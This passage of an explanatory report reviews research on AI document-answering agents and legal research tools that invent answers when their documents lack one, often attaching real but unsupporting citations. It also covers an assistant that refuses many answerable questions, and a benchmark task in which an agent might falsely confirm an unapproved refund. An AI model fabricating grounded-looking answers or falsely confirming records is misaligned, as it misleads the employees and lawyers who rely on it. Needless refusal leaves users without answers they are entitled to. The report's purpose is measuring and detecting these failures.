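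Temperature had a clearer effect on a different failure. With long inputs, models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of responses at a temperature of zero and 2% at 1.0. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7's rate fell from 2.6% to 0.05%. A little randomness can break the loop that a model gets stuck in when it always picks the most probable word. A repetitive reply is much less likely to mislead an employee than an invented retention period.

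### Real policies with one answer removed

Models can't answer questions about fictional companies from memory, but employees also ask about subjects that models know something about, such as tax, visas or pensions. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested this with real questions and answers about Singapore government policies. Their benchmark, PolicyBench, contains 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. For each question, they removed the entry that answered it and kept the others. They had already filtered out similar entries so that no remaining entry should reveal the answer.

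The test used one model, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with different instructions. The basic prompt instructed the model to cite its sources and to say when it found nothing relevant. The stricter prompt instructed it to rely only on the supplied text and to abstain if the information was missing.

| What GPT-4o received | Abstained, basic prompt | Abstained, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
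| No documents | 1.8% | not tested |
| All the remaining entries | 26.6% | 49.2% |
| The five most similar entries | 40.2% | 60.7% |

With no documents, GPT-4o abstained on only six of the 331 questions. In HERB, the same model without documents recognised 89% of the unanswerable questions. The instructions differed, but the subject of the questions is probably the main reason for the difference. A model can try to answer a question about visas from memory, but it has no information about an employee of an unknown company.

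When GPT-4o answered from memory, without documents, only 24% of its answers were at least partly correct. The stricter prompt with five entries gave the best results. The right reply in this test was always to abstain, but the model still answered 130 questions, and about 87 of those answers were mostly wrong. That is 26% of all the questions.

Foo and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained less when it received all the entries than when it received five, the opposite of what happened in HERB. More text can make it easier to confirm that the documents lack an answer, but it also gives the model more material to build an answer from.

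The abstention rate also varied by subject. It was above 80% for driving rules and 75% for health insurance, although the insurance set has only 29 questions. A company that tests its agent on one department's documents may therefore find a different rate on another's.

### Missing one step of several

Answering an employee's question often requires facts from several documents, only some of which exist. Suppose someone asks whether the Polish office may now destroy the files from a 2018 supplier audit. The audit report gives the date, but no document says how long the Polish office must keep the files. An agent that finds the report has part of the information it needs, and it can fill the gap with the retention period for Germany.

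*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate unanswerable questions, called CRUMQs, for any collection of documents. The software gathers recent news and research articles that cover the collection's subjects but are not in the collection. A language model then writes a question that can only be answered by combining two to six passages, at least one of which comes from an outside article. The collection lacks all the facts needed to answer some questions, and only one of the facts needed for others.

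The software then searches the original collection with each question and discards any that the ten best passages can answer. Further checks remove questions that do not require several steps. The researchers generated 3,048 questions this way from two public collections. The method guarantees less firmly than RIKER's database that the answers are missing from the collection, because a search can miss a passage and the model that wrote the questions also checked them.

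RAG systems using GPT-4o gave fewer acceptable responses to these questions than to simpler ones that Liu and colleagues generated for the same collections with an earlier method. The share of acceptable responses fell as the number of steps a question required rose. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models have more trouble with a gap before the last step.

CRUMQs also reduce a flaw in older tests of multi-step questions, which models can often pass without connecting the facts. For example, a model could answer where a company's founder was born without identifying the founder if only one document mentions a birthplace. Liu and colleagues estimate that such shortcuts could account for up to 97% of a model's performance on an earlier benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, and up to 24% on CRUMQs. A high score on the older tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice when a fact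 it needs is missing.

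## Tests of products in use

The vendor of a document-answering product decides how the software searches, what instructions the language model receives and when the product declines to answer. Outsiders can rarely inspect those choices, but they can test the finished product by asking it questions. Few published tests include unanswerable questions. Most measure accuracy or citations, which only partly show what a product does when the documents lack an answer.

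### Three products with the same documents

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial products: OpenAI's and Google's document-search services, and CustomGPT.ai, which their employer sells. They asked each product 1,000 short factual questions and repeated the test three times.

The researchers had collected one web page as the source for each question. When they checked the collection, 18 of the answers were missing. The page for each of these questions was a near-miss passage, about the right subject but without the answer. The researchers kept the 18 questions as a test of abstention, which gave 54 trials per product. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product had written them.

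| Product and model | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered | Answered although the documents lacked the answer | True answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 6 of 12 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 33 of 53 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 6 of 9 |

Google's product had the highest overall accuracy, but it gave an answer in all but one of the 54 unanswerable trials. The overall score does not reflect this fault well, partly because unanswerable questions made up less than 2% of the test, and partly because many of the unsupported answers, which came from model memory, were true and counted as successes. If only false answers count as failures, Google's product failed in 37% of the unanswerable trials, OpenAI's in 11% and CustomGPT.ai's in 6%.

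Few answers from memory would be true in a private collection, and Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that always answers would fabricate instead. They did not test this, and a model might also decline more often when it knows nothing about the subject. GPT-5.4 handled all 20 of Sun and colleagues' unanswerable questions about a fictional company but answered 4 of the 18 here.

CustomGPT.ai declined about 10% of the questions that the documents could answer, and in 89% of those cases its search had returned no sources. When a wrong answer lost four points and any answer to an unanswerable question counted as wrong, OpenAI's product averaged 0.86 points per question, Google's 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.77. When a wrong answer lost nine points, CustomGPT.ai's product overtook Google's, while OpenAI's stayed first.

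The researchers' employment is an obvious conflict of interest, although their own product came last on their main score and they published every answer and grade. They later found that the products had received different instructions. OpenAI's and Google's products were told to rely on the documents and were told how to decline, but CustomGPT.ai was not told to decline. This should have favoured the competitors, which makes the result for Google's product more striking.

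Other choices limit how far the result applies. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting in all three products, and Google's product ran a Flash model because the researchers' account allowed too few requests to the Pro model. The 54 trials also used only 18 questions. OpenAI's product answered four of the 18 and CustomGPT.ai answered three, a difference too small to be meaningful. The gap between Google's product and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

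### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search a much larger collection, including court decisions, statutes and commentary. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of them in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers.

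The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools fail. The set included 80 general legal questions, 70 about rules that vary by place or time, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that rested on a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 and agreed with 85% of the original grades.

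The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it (a "misgrounded" answer). Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%.

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate largely because it gave so few complete answers. It gave incomplete replies, meaning refusals or correct statements without a citation, to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% for Westlaw's tool and 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining replies, close to half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, as were a similar share of Westlaw's and about one in five of Lexis+ AI's.

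These rates do not measure failure to abstain, because Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had access, at least in principle, to the documents needed for every question. The tools often erred by finding the wrong source or misreading the right one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of hallucinated answers and inapplicable sources contributed to 38%. A source might be inapplicable because it came from another jurisdiction or because a later court had overruled it. Citing the German schedule for the Polish office is the same kind of mistake.

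One question had no possible answer because it asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Lexis+ AI named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, perhaps because of the matching name, although a different judge had written the opinion. But the tools generally did best on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the mistake, and Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer. Xie and colleagues likewise found that models handle false premises better than other flaws in a question.

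The misgrounded answers look more trustworthy than they are. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* to support the opposite of what the Court had held. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in that the links led to real documents.

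Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the answer is written and leaves out cases marked as overruled. If so, lawyers don't see the warning they most need, that the case was overruled.

A public defender describes the same problem in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, an AI tool may give an answer that sounds reasonable and cites a real case, but the case does not support the answer. This anecdote gives no error rate, but the question is an ordinary one and was not written to make the tool fail.

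### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters disputed the results. The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main AI tool, and the omission drew criticism, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Stanford replied that the company had refused several requests for access and that the tool was not yet generally available, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The researchers tested the tool later in May and added the results.

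Thomson Reuters then said its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Mike Dahn, head of product management at Westlaw, encouraged customers to compare products themselves.

LexisNexis said that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. LexisNexis also promoted the result that favoured it in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

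The 90% and Stanford's figure of 42% accuracy for the same tool measure different things. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. They also counted refusals as failures when measuring accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the 33% of answers they found hallucinated with the roughly 10% that the company considers inaccurate. Easier questions could explain that gap, but a customer would need to see the company's questions and grading to know.

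Longer answers also have more chances to contain at least one error, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) checks each claim separately, which avoids penalising a tool for writing more.

### Later tests of legal tools

Both companies have since changed their products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the Stanford study predates LexisNexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which it dates to August 2025.

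In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). The AI tools were more accurate than lawyers. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third legal research company, vLex, withdrew before publication (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). Results from companies that volunteer may be better than those of the market as a whole.

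*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both market leaders on 1,647 questions similar to the Polish one, each about whether a particular US state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile over six months. Always answering "yes" would have been right about half the time.

Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time, and the one in Lexis+ AI, which uses Protégé, was right 64% of the time. The two tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed but also reported 596 that were not in the lawyers' survey, so about half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it reported that Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The sections it cited were about recovering food stamp debts and child support, and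 none allows that deduction. On this question alone, 20 of the tool's answers incorrectly indicated that the state had this power.

Lexis+ AI reported only 97 rules that were not in the survey, but it found just 29% of the rules that were. Because it returns a list of states, a state it missed looks the same as one with no such rule. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

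The government lawyers had missed some rules, so a few of the apparent errors were correct. Afane and colleagues checked 47 of Westlaw's apparent errors and found that only 5 were real rules. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. Some of the researchers had helped to build a competing research tool, which scored 83%.

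Better language models may not solve the problem on their own. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no steady fall in the rate of invented citations. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The comparison covered general models, not legal products, and several stronger models have appeared since.

### True statements about the wrong company

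A product can also give an accurate fact about something the user did not ask about. In *Attribute or Abstain*, Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed (2026) studied this with questions about businesses in six African countries. They included 24 fictitious company names, for which the only right response was to report nothing. They compared two simple search systems with Konexium, an agent that plans its own research, checks companies against quality rules and attaches a source to every fact. Gibba founded Konexium, which had not yet launched. All three systems used the same language model.

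Neither simple system stated any facts about the fictitious companies. Konexium reported on other, real companies for 5 of the 24 names. When asked about "Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd", it returned 17 different firms. Nearly all the substituted companies offered consulting, outsourcing or company registration. Gibba and colleagues think that the software treated a question about whether a company was registered in Nigeria as a request for registration services. Its quality rules checked each firm it found, but nothing checked whether that firm was the one the user had named.

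Konexium had no function for looking up one named company and never began researching the other 19 names, so its empty replies for them were no better evidence of caution. Counting empty replies as abstentions makes the agent look careful, because it left 89% of the unanswerable items blank. On the questions it researched, it left only 55% blank. A buyer testing a product should therefore check whether the product searched before reporting that it found nothing.

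Human reviewers also missed the wrong-company answers. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims without knowing which system had produced each one. They marked claims about the wrong company as supported because the cited page did describe that company. By their labels, the cited pages supported 97% of the agent's claims, compared with 50% under the study's written rule that a claim must concern the company the user asked about. The reviewers also got two of five control items wrong, so Gibba and colleagues consider this check a failure. Most of the study's labels come from a language model, and a model from another developer agreed with it almost completely on the same sample.

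The same substitution could happen inside a law firm. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test collection of legal files in which different clients have nearly identical documents, so an agent can easily answer from the wrong client's records. The paper also reports that two sets of test questions made with an existing generator contained only answerable questions, so a company that relied on such a set could not tell whether its agent abstains when the documents lack an answer.

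### Overstating what the documents say

A claim can be unsupported without involving an invented figure or the wrong company. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They varied the number of documents, up to 300, and asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

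One researcher checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence. For ChatGPT and Gemini, 40% of responses contained at least one unsupported statement, compared with 13% for NotebookLM. Most of these statements exaggerated or embellished the contents of a document. For example, some responses presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact, or included the unsupported claim that an article was written for a general audience. A few statements were more serious, such as ChatGPT's description of the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

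Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate of flawed responses to its citations, but the samples are too small to establish this. With 15 responses each, two equally reliable tools would still show a gap as large as six flawed responses to two about one time in five. The tools also differed in their models and in how they handled documents. The study shows that products add unsupported claims to otherwise useful answers, as a company's tool would if its summary presented the draft seven-year retention period as settled policy. It does not measure how often products fail to abstain, because its questions were about things that the documents covered.

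### A research assistant that usually declines

Munin, an assistant for searching a research group's own scientific papers, did much better when the requested material was missing. Its builders, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, tested it with three open models in *MuninAI* (2026), asking about 100 papers that do not exist. None of the models presented a real paper from the collection as the one requested. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family declined 98 and 100 of the requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b clearly declined 72, and most of its other runs ended without a reply.

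Zero failures in 100 requests is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The count also covers only citations to papers in the group's own collection. A request for a nonexistent paper is easier to recognise than a missing fact in a collection of related papers.

The builders therefore ran a harder test. They took 50 questions, removed the papers that answered them and cut off internet access. Each of the three models answered between 1 and 5 of the 50 questions wrongly and declined most of the rest. On questions they had answered correctly with the papers present, the models declined 80% to 89% of the time. Fischer and colleagues attribute these results to the software around the model, which requires a supporting sentence from a paper before it accepts an answer.

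This caution also led the models to decline 30% to 42% of the same questions when the papers were present and the internet was still off. On a larger set of questions, internet access reduced the Qwen models' refusals from about a quarter to 7%, but a company's private records would not be on the internet. Munin's builders produced these figures by testing it on their own collection.

In a simpler set-up in the same study, Fischer and colleagues gave the Qwen models the five best search results and no further tools. The models declined 50% and 75% of the questions, compared with 4% and 23% without any search results. The results often lacked the needed detail, which led the models to decline. Joren and colleagues, by contrast, found that models abstain less when they receive passages. Passages can therefore make a model either more or less likely to answer, depending on the model and on what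 the passages contain.

### Why incident counts miss these failures

Companies may also look to counts of reported incidents, which can make fabrication seem rare because they include only the failures that someone noticed and reported. ChatSee's incident tally, for example, puts hallucination at under 10%. An employee who receives a plausible "ten years" with a working link sees no reason to report it.

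Suppose an agent fabricates 100 answers and fails visibly another 100 times, for example by returning an error message. If employees report 60 of the visible failures and 5 of the fabrications, fabrications make up less than 8% of the reports, although they were half of all failures. The reports would be a poor basis for deciding which problem the company should fix first.

Court records have the same gap. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Afane and colleagues note that reported incidents have come mostly from consumer chatbots, not from legal research products. Chatbots may make more mistakes, as GPT-4 did when Magesh and colleagues compared it with the legal tools. But invented cases are also easier to expose than real cases cited for the wrong point, because an opponent can look up the name without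 having to read the case. The number of reports is not enough to tell these explanations apart. To estimate how often its agent fabricates, a company would have to check a random sample of answers, including those nobody complained about.

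## Why an invented answer with a real citation is hard to catch

Checking a random sample of answers helps only if the reviewer can recognise a fabrication, and the Polish answer would pass a quick check. A reviewer who opens the German schedule to look for the number will find it, and may not notice that the schedule is for the wrong country.

An invented answer is harder to catch when it cites a real document than when it cites an invented document or court case, because one search for an invented title is enough to reveal the problem. Software can test whether a link works, but someone has to read the page to learn whether it supports the answer.

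### Five kinds of misleading citation

Each answer below cites a real document, and each error takes a different check to find.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | "Ten years", citing the German schedule | Which office the schedule covers |
| Wrong period | A rule for 2018 files, citing a schedule for files created since 2022 | Which dates the schedule covers |
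| Draft taken for final | "Seven years", citing the group draft | Whether anyone adopted the draft |
| Silence taken for "no" | "Poland has no retention period", citing the German schedule | Every other document that might contain one |
| Answer from memory, citation added | A period recalled from training, citing a Polish audit report that gives none | Whether the page states the period or only mentions the subject |

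A model can attribute a real rule to the wrong document. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection law, in which some deadlines, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach, appear only in the implementing regulations and not in the statute. In six of nine responses, models attributed such a deadline to an article of the statute. In two of four responses about a repealed article, models invented content for it. These samples are tiny, but the first error would be hard to notice because the deadline is real.

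Drafts and outdated files cause trouble because they look like current ones. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, includes a settlement calculation in which some of the available figures are drafts or copies. Another task includes a saved train page from an earlier trip.

Agents can also answer "yes" when the records contain no evidence for it. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer asks the agent to confirm that a file arrived, but no file did. In another task, a user writes that Finance approved a refund by phone that morning. The company's handbook requires a recorded approval and there is none, so the agent must not confirm the refund. A careless agent could confirm it anyway and cite the handbook.

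### Citations added after the answer

Readers tend to assume that a citation shows where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used the document to produce the statement.

They illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite the second document just because it contains the word "Berlin". Similarly, a model that guesses "ten years" could cite any document about audit files that contains those words.

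Some systems make this likely because they write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. In others, the model produces the citations itself. Wallat and colleagues tested one of these, Command R+, which the AI company Cohere trained to answer from documents. It selects the documents to cite, drafts an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with citations.

The researchers took short statements that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They appended each statement to a different document, where it had no factual context, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document

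- 12% of the time if they had picked the document at random;
- 57% of the time if the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it;
- 55% of the time if the model had cited the document for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of citations in RAG answers. The experiment does not measure that share, because the researchers planted the matching words themselves and the document that supported the statement could still be among the passages. The model may have used that document and then added a second, worthless citation. The result does show that this model readily cites a document on the right subject because it contains the right words, and near-miss passages often fit that description.

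GPT-5, a newer model, also had trouble matching claims to sources. In *Benchmarking Complex Multimodal Document Processing Pipelines*, Singh and Raj (2026) tested it on public documents such as financial filings, contracts and research papers. In 800 examples, the retrieved text supported about 85% of the model's checkable claims, but its citation precision was only 0.61. The model therefore seems to have often given the wrong citation for claims that the retrieved text did support. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which relied partly on near-exact text matching and could reject a correct paraphrase. Many of the questions also asked for the main contribution of a scientific paper, which is not a typical office question.

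If correct answers often come with bad citations, a reviewer who finds a bad citation still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong.

### One passage can confirm an answer, but none can rule it out

If the reviewer notices that the German schedule does not cover Poland, they know that the citation does not support the answer, but a Polish schedule might still exist and might also set ten years. One passage from such a schedule would be enough to confirm the answer, but to establish that the agent should have abstained, the reviewer has to rule out every other document in the corpus. At one minute per document, reading half a million documents would take more than 8,000 hours.

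Researchers who know the expected answer can automate the search for it. Chandradevan and colleagues scanned all 266,969 passages that their seven agents received after the answers had been removed from the index, and found none that contained an expected answer or came from its source article. A company reviewer who doesn't know the Polish retention period cannot search for it this way.

An unsuccessful search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search is. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that the corpus contains the answer, and *r* the probability that the search would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the corpus contains the answer is

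*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

If *p* is 50% and *r* is 80%, this comes to about 17%. A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce it to about 4%. But repeated searches are rarely independent. If the schedule is in Polish, a second query in English will probably miss it for the same reason the first one did.

Checking software therefore needs a label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining technical documentation, compares claims in support replies with an expert's answer. Its instructions offer three labels: "correct", "incorrect" and "unverifiable". The third applies when the expert's answer does not address the claim, so silence does not count as confirmation. Someone must still decide what to do with the unverifiable claims.

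### What citations do to readers' trust

People trust answers more when they come with citations, even bad ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read AI-generated search answers on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each one was. Reference links significantly raised trust. Among participants who saw links, replacing valid references with invented, broken or otherwise invalid ones made no significant difference to trust.

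In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of citations had some effect on trust. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and received answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant, and others were picked at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

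The difference between the studies may come from how obvious the bad citations were. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, which could reveal that the page was about something else. The German schedule has a title that looks relevant, so the title would not reveal the problem.

#### How often people check

Most people say they check chatbot answers at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 US users of AI chatbots, only 39 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*).

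Recorded behaviour suggests that people check only a small share of answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though merely moving the mouse over a citation counted as checking it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on only about 12% of references even for the chatbot whose references got the most attention. Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate, but being asked to judge accuracy should have encouraged them to check.

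A larger experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), tracked whether 308 participants opened the sources attached to answers. Each participant saw sources in four tasks. A total of 189 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks.

These participants were mostly answering questions with little at stake. An employee who will sign a compliance report may check more carefully, but may also trust a company document more than a website.

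#### What happens when people open a source

The same experiment comes closest to the Polish example, because it paired wrong answers with real sources on the right subject. The researchers chose two-option questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They attached three sources to some of the answers. The sources were generally accurate, so a careful reader could find the mistake.

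| What accompanied the wrong answer | Participants who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Three sources | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% |
| An explanation and three sources | 76.9% |

Sources made people somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had not followed the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it. But more than three quarters still accepted the wrong answer when it came with both an explanation and sources, as answers from enterprise agents often do. Some would have picked that answer without any AI, since the questions were chosen to be difficult.

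Opening the source would probably help less in the Polish example, because the German schedule contains the number the agent gave, while the page with Brazil's population contradicts the claim about South America. Gibba and colleagues' reviewers accepted pages about the wrong company as support, and a lawyer could do the same with the real decisions that the legal tools in the Stanford study cited for the wrong point.

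Plain warnings help readers more than links do. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was deliberately made worse by drawing on weak passages or model memory. The workers initially trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. That rose to 165 after they read truthful notes about both answers, such as a statement that one had "no traceable origin". In the other 135, they still did not prefer the better answer, often because the worse one seemed clearer or more practical.

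Warren and colleagues also tested confidence labels, percentages and source icons on 5,151 people. These had a small effect on trust, and the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. An employee who receives "ten years" may never learn that it was wrong, so the effect could last. Accurate labels require software that can detect which answers lack support.

### How well software checks an answer

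A groundedness checker usually splits an answer into separate claims and compares each with the retrieved passages. Some checkers are small models trained for this task, and others are general language models given written instructions. The checker gives each claim or answer a label or a suspicion score, and the company sets the score at which an answer goes to a reviewer.

Checkers are often scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing scores 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, averaged 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with human labels. Its scores on individual datasets ranged from 60.2% to 90.0%, so a checker's average may be a poor predictor of its performance on a particular company's documents.

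Training can make smaller models much more accurate judges. In *MARCH* (2026), training on document-based questions raised a small model's average accuracy from 55% to about 75%.

Test scores can also be far too high when researchers plant the errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector and measured it by F1, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its flags that are right. It scored 99.6% on a dataset built by telling a model to hallucinate, but only 66–69% on errors that models made naturally. Chen and colleagues also found that an ordinary language model, asked to judge the answers, was competitive with specialised detectors.

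*Deepchecks* (2026), a vendor's test of its own checker, shows a similar pattern. It compares the checker with RAGAS, an open tool, on three datasets, and both did best on the one in which GPT-4 had generated the errors. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 for Deepchecks and from 0.65 to 0.83 for RAGAS. The AUC is the chance that a checker rates a random unsupported answer as more suspicious than a random supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

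#### Where checkers are likely to fail

A checker that reads each claim in isolation can miss the error when the cited passage is a near miss. The German schedule supports the claim "the retention period is ten years". The error appears only if the claim includes "for the Polish office", and such details often appear only in the question. Wallat and colleagues note the same difficulty with the word "tallest", which a checker cannot assess without knowing that the answer is about penguins. The checker in *Mind the Gap* receives the customer's question along with each claim, which should help.

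Giving the judge the question may not be enough, however. The small and medium-sized models that Wang and colleagues tested often failed to recognise a near-miss passage, even when asked directly whether it applied. A company that uses a similar model as a judge should expect it to miss many of these errors, though stronger models may do better.

A checker that compares claims with one document at a time can flag correct answers that combine documents and accept wrong ones. Suppose an audit report dates a file to 2018 and a Polish schedule requires the office to keep it for six years. The checker may flag the correct answer, "until 2024", because neither document states it. If the agent instead combines the report with the German schedule and answers "until 2028", the checker may find the date in the report and the ten years in the schedule, and accept both.

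A groundedness checker also passes false answers if the documents support them. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own detector.

### A worked example

At a hypothetical company, employees ask an AI agent 1,000 questions. The documents contain answers to 900 of them, and the agent answers all 900 correctly. Of the 100 unanswerable questions, the agent abstains on 70 and invents answers to 30.

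A checker then examines the 930 answers, catching 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flagging 5% of the good answers. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, about ten points above Qwen3-32B's average. It flags 24 of the 30 fabrications and 45 of the 900 good answers, so only 24 of its 69 flags (35%) are correct. Because good answers outnumber fabrications by 30 to 1, even a 5% false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

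The checker passes 855 good answers and 6 fabrications. This reduces the share of fabrications among the answers that employees receive without a warning from 3.2% (30 of 930) to 0.7% (6 of 861), but the six that remain are harder to find.

Suppose a reviewer samples 50 of the 861 unflagged answers. Each fabrication has a 50/861 chance, about 5.8%, of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the six is approximately

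1 − (1 − 50/861)⁶ ≈ 30%

About seven times in ten, then, the sample contains no fabrications at all, and the company might conclude that the checker catches everything.

The company can make the checker stricter, but this creates more work for reviewers. The table compares the original setting with a hypothetical stricter one, and with a case in which most fabrications are based on near-miss passages and the checker catches only 40%.

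| Checker | Flags | Real fabrications among the flags | Fabrications that pass | Chance that a sample of 50 contains one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 69 | 24 (35%) | 6 of 861 | 30% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 15% | 162 | 27 (17%) | 3 of 768 | 18% |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 5% | 57 | 12 (21%) | 18 of 873 | 66% |

The stricter setting catches three more fabrications but also raises 90 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does and how many flags the reviewers can examine carefully.

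The sampling figures also depend on the reviewer recognising every fabrication in the sample. If the reviewer sees "ten years" in the German schedule but fails to notice the country half the time, the chance of catching any of the six fabrications in the original example falls from 30% to about 16%. Even a reviewer who never made that mistake would have to examine about 340 of the 861 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fabrication.

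## What invented answers cost in legal and compliance work

The more expensive a mistake would be, the more checking is worthwhile. Mistakes can be expensive in legal and compliance work, where people act on the answer and the right answer is often that the documents contain nothing on the subject. A lawyer may need to know that no clause in a contract limits a supplier's liability. A privacy officer may need to know that no policy covers sending customer data to a contractor abroad, or that the company has no record of a customer's consent.

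### When "nothing" is a finding

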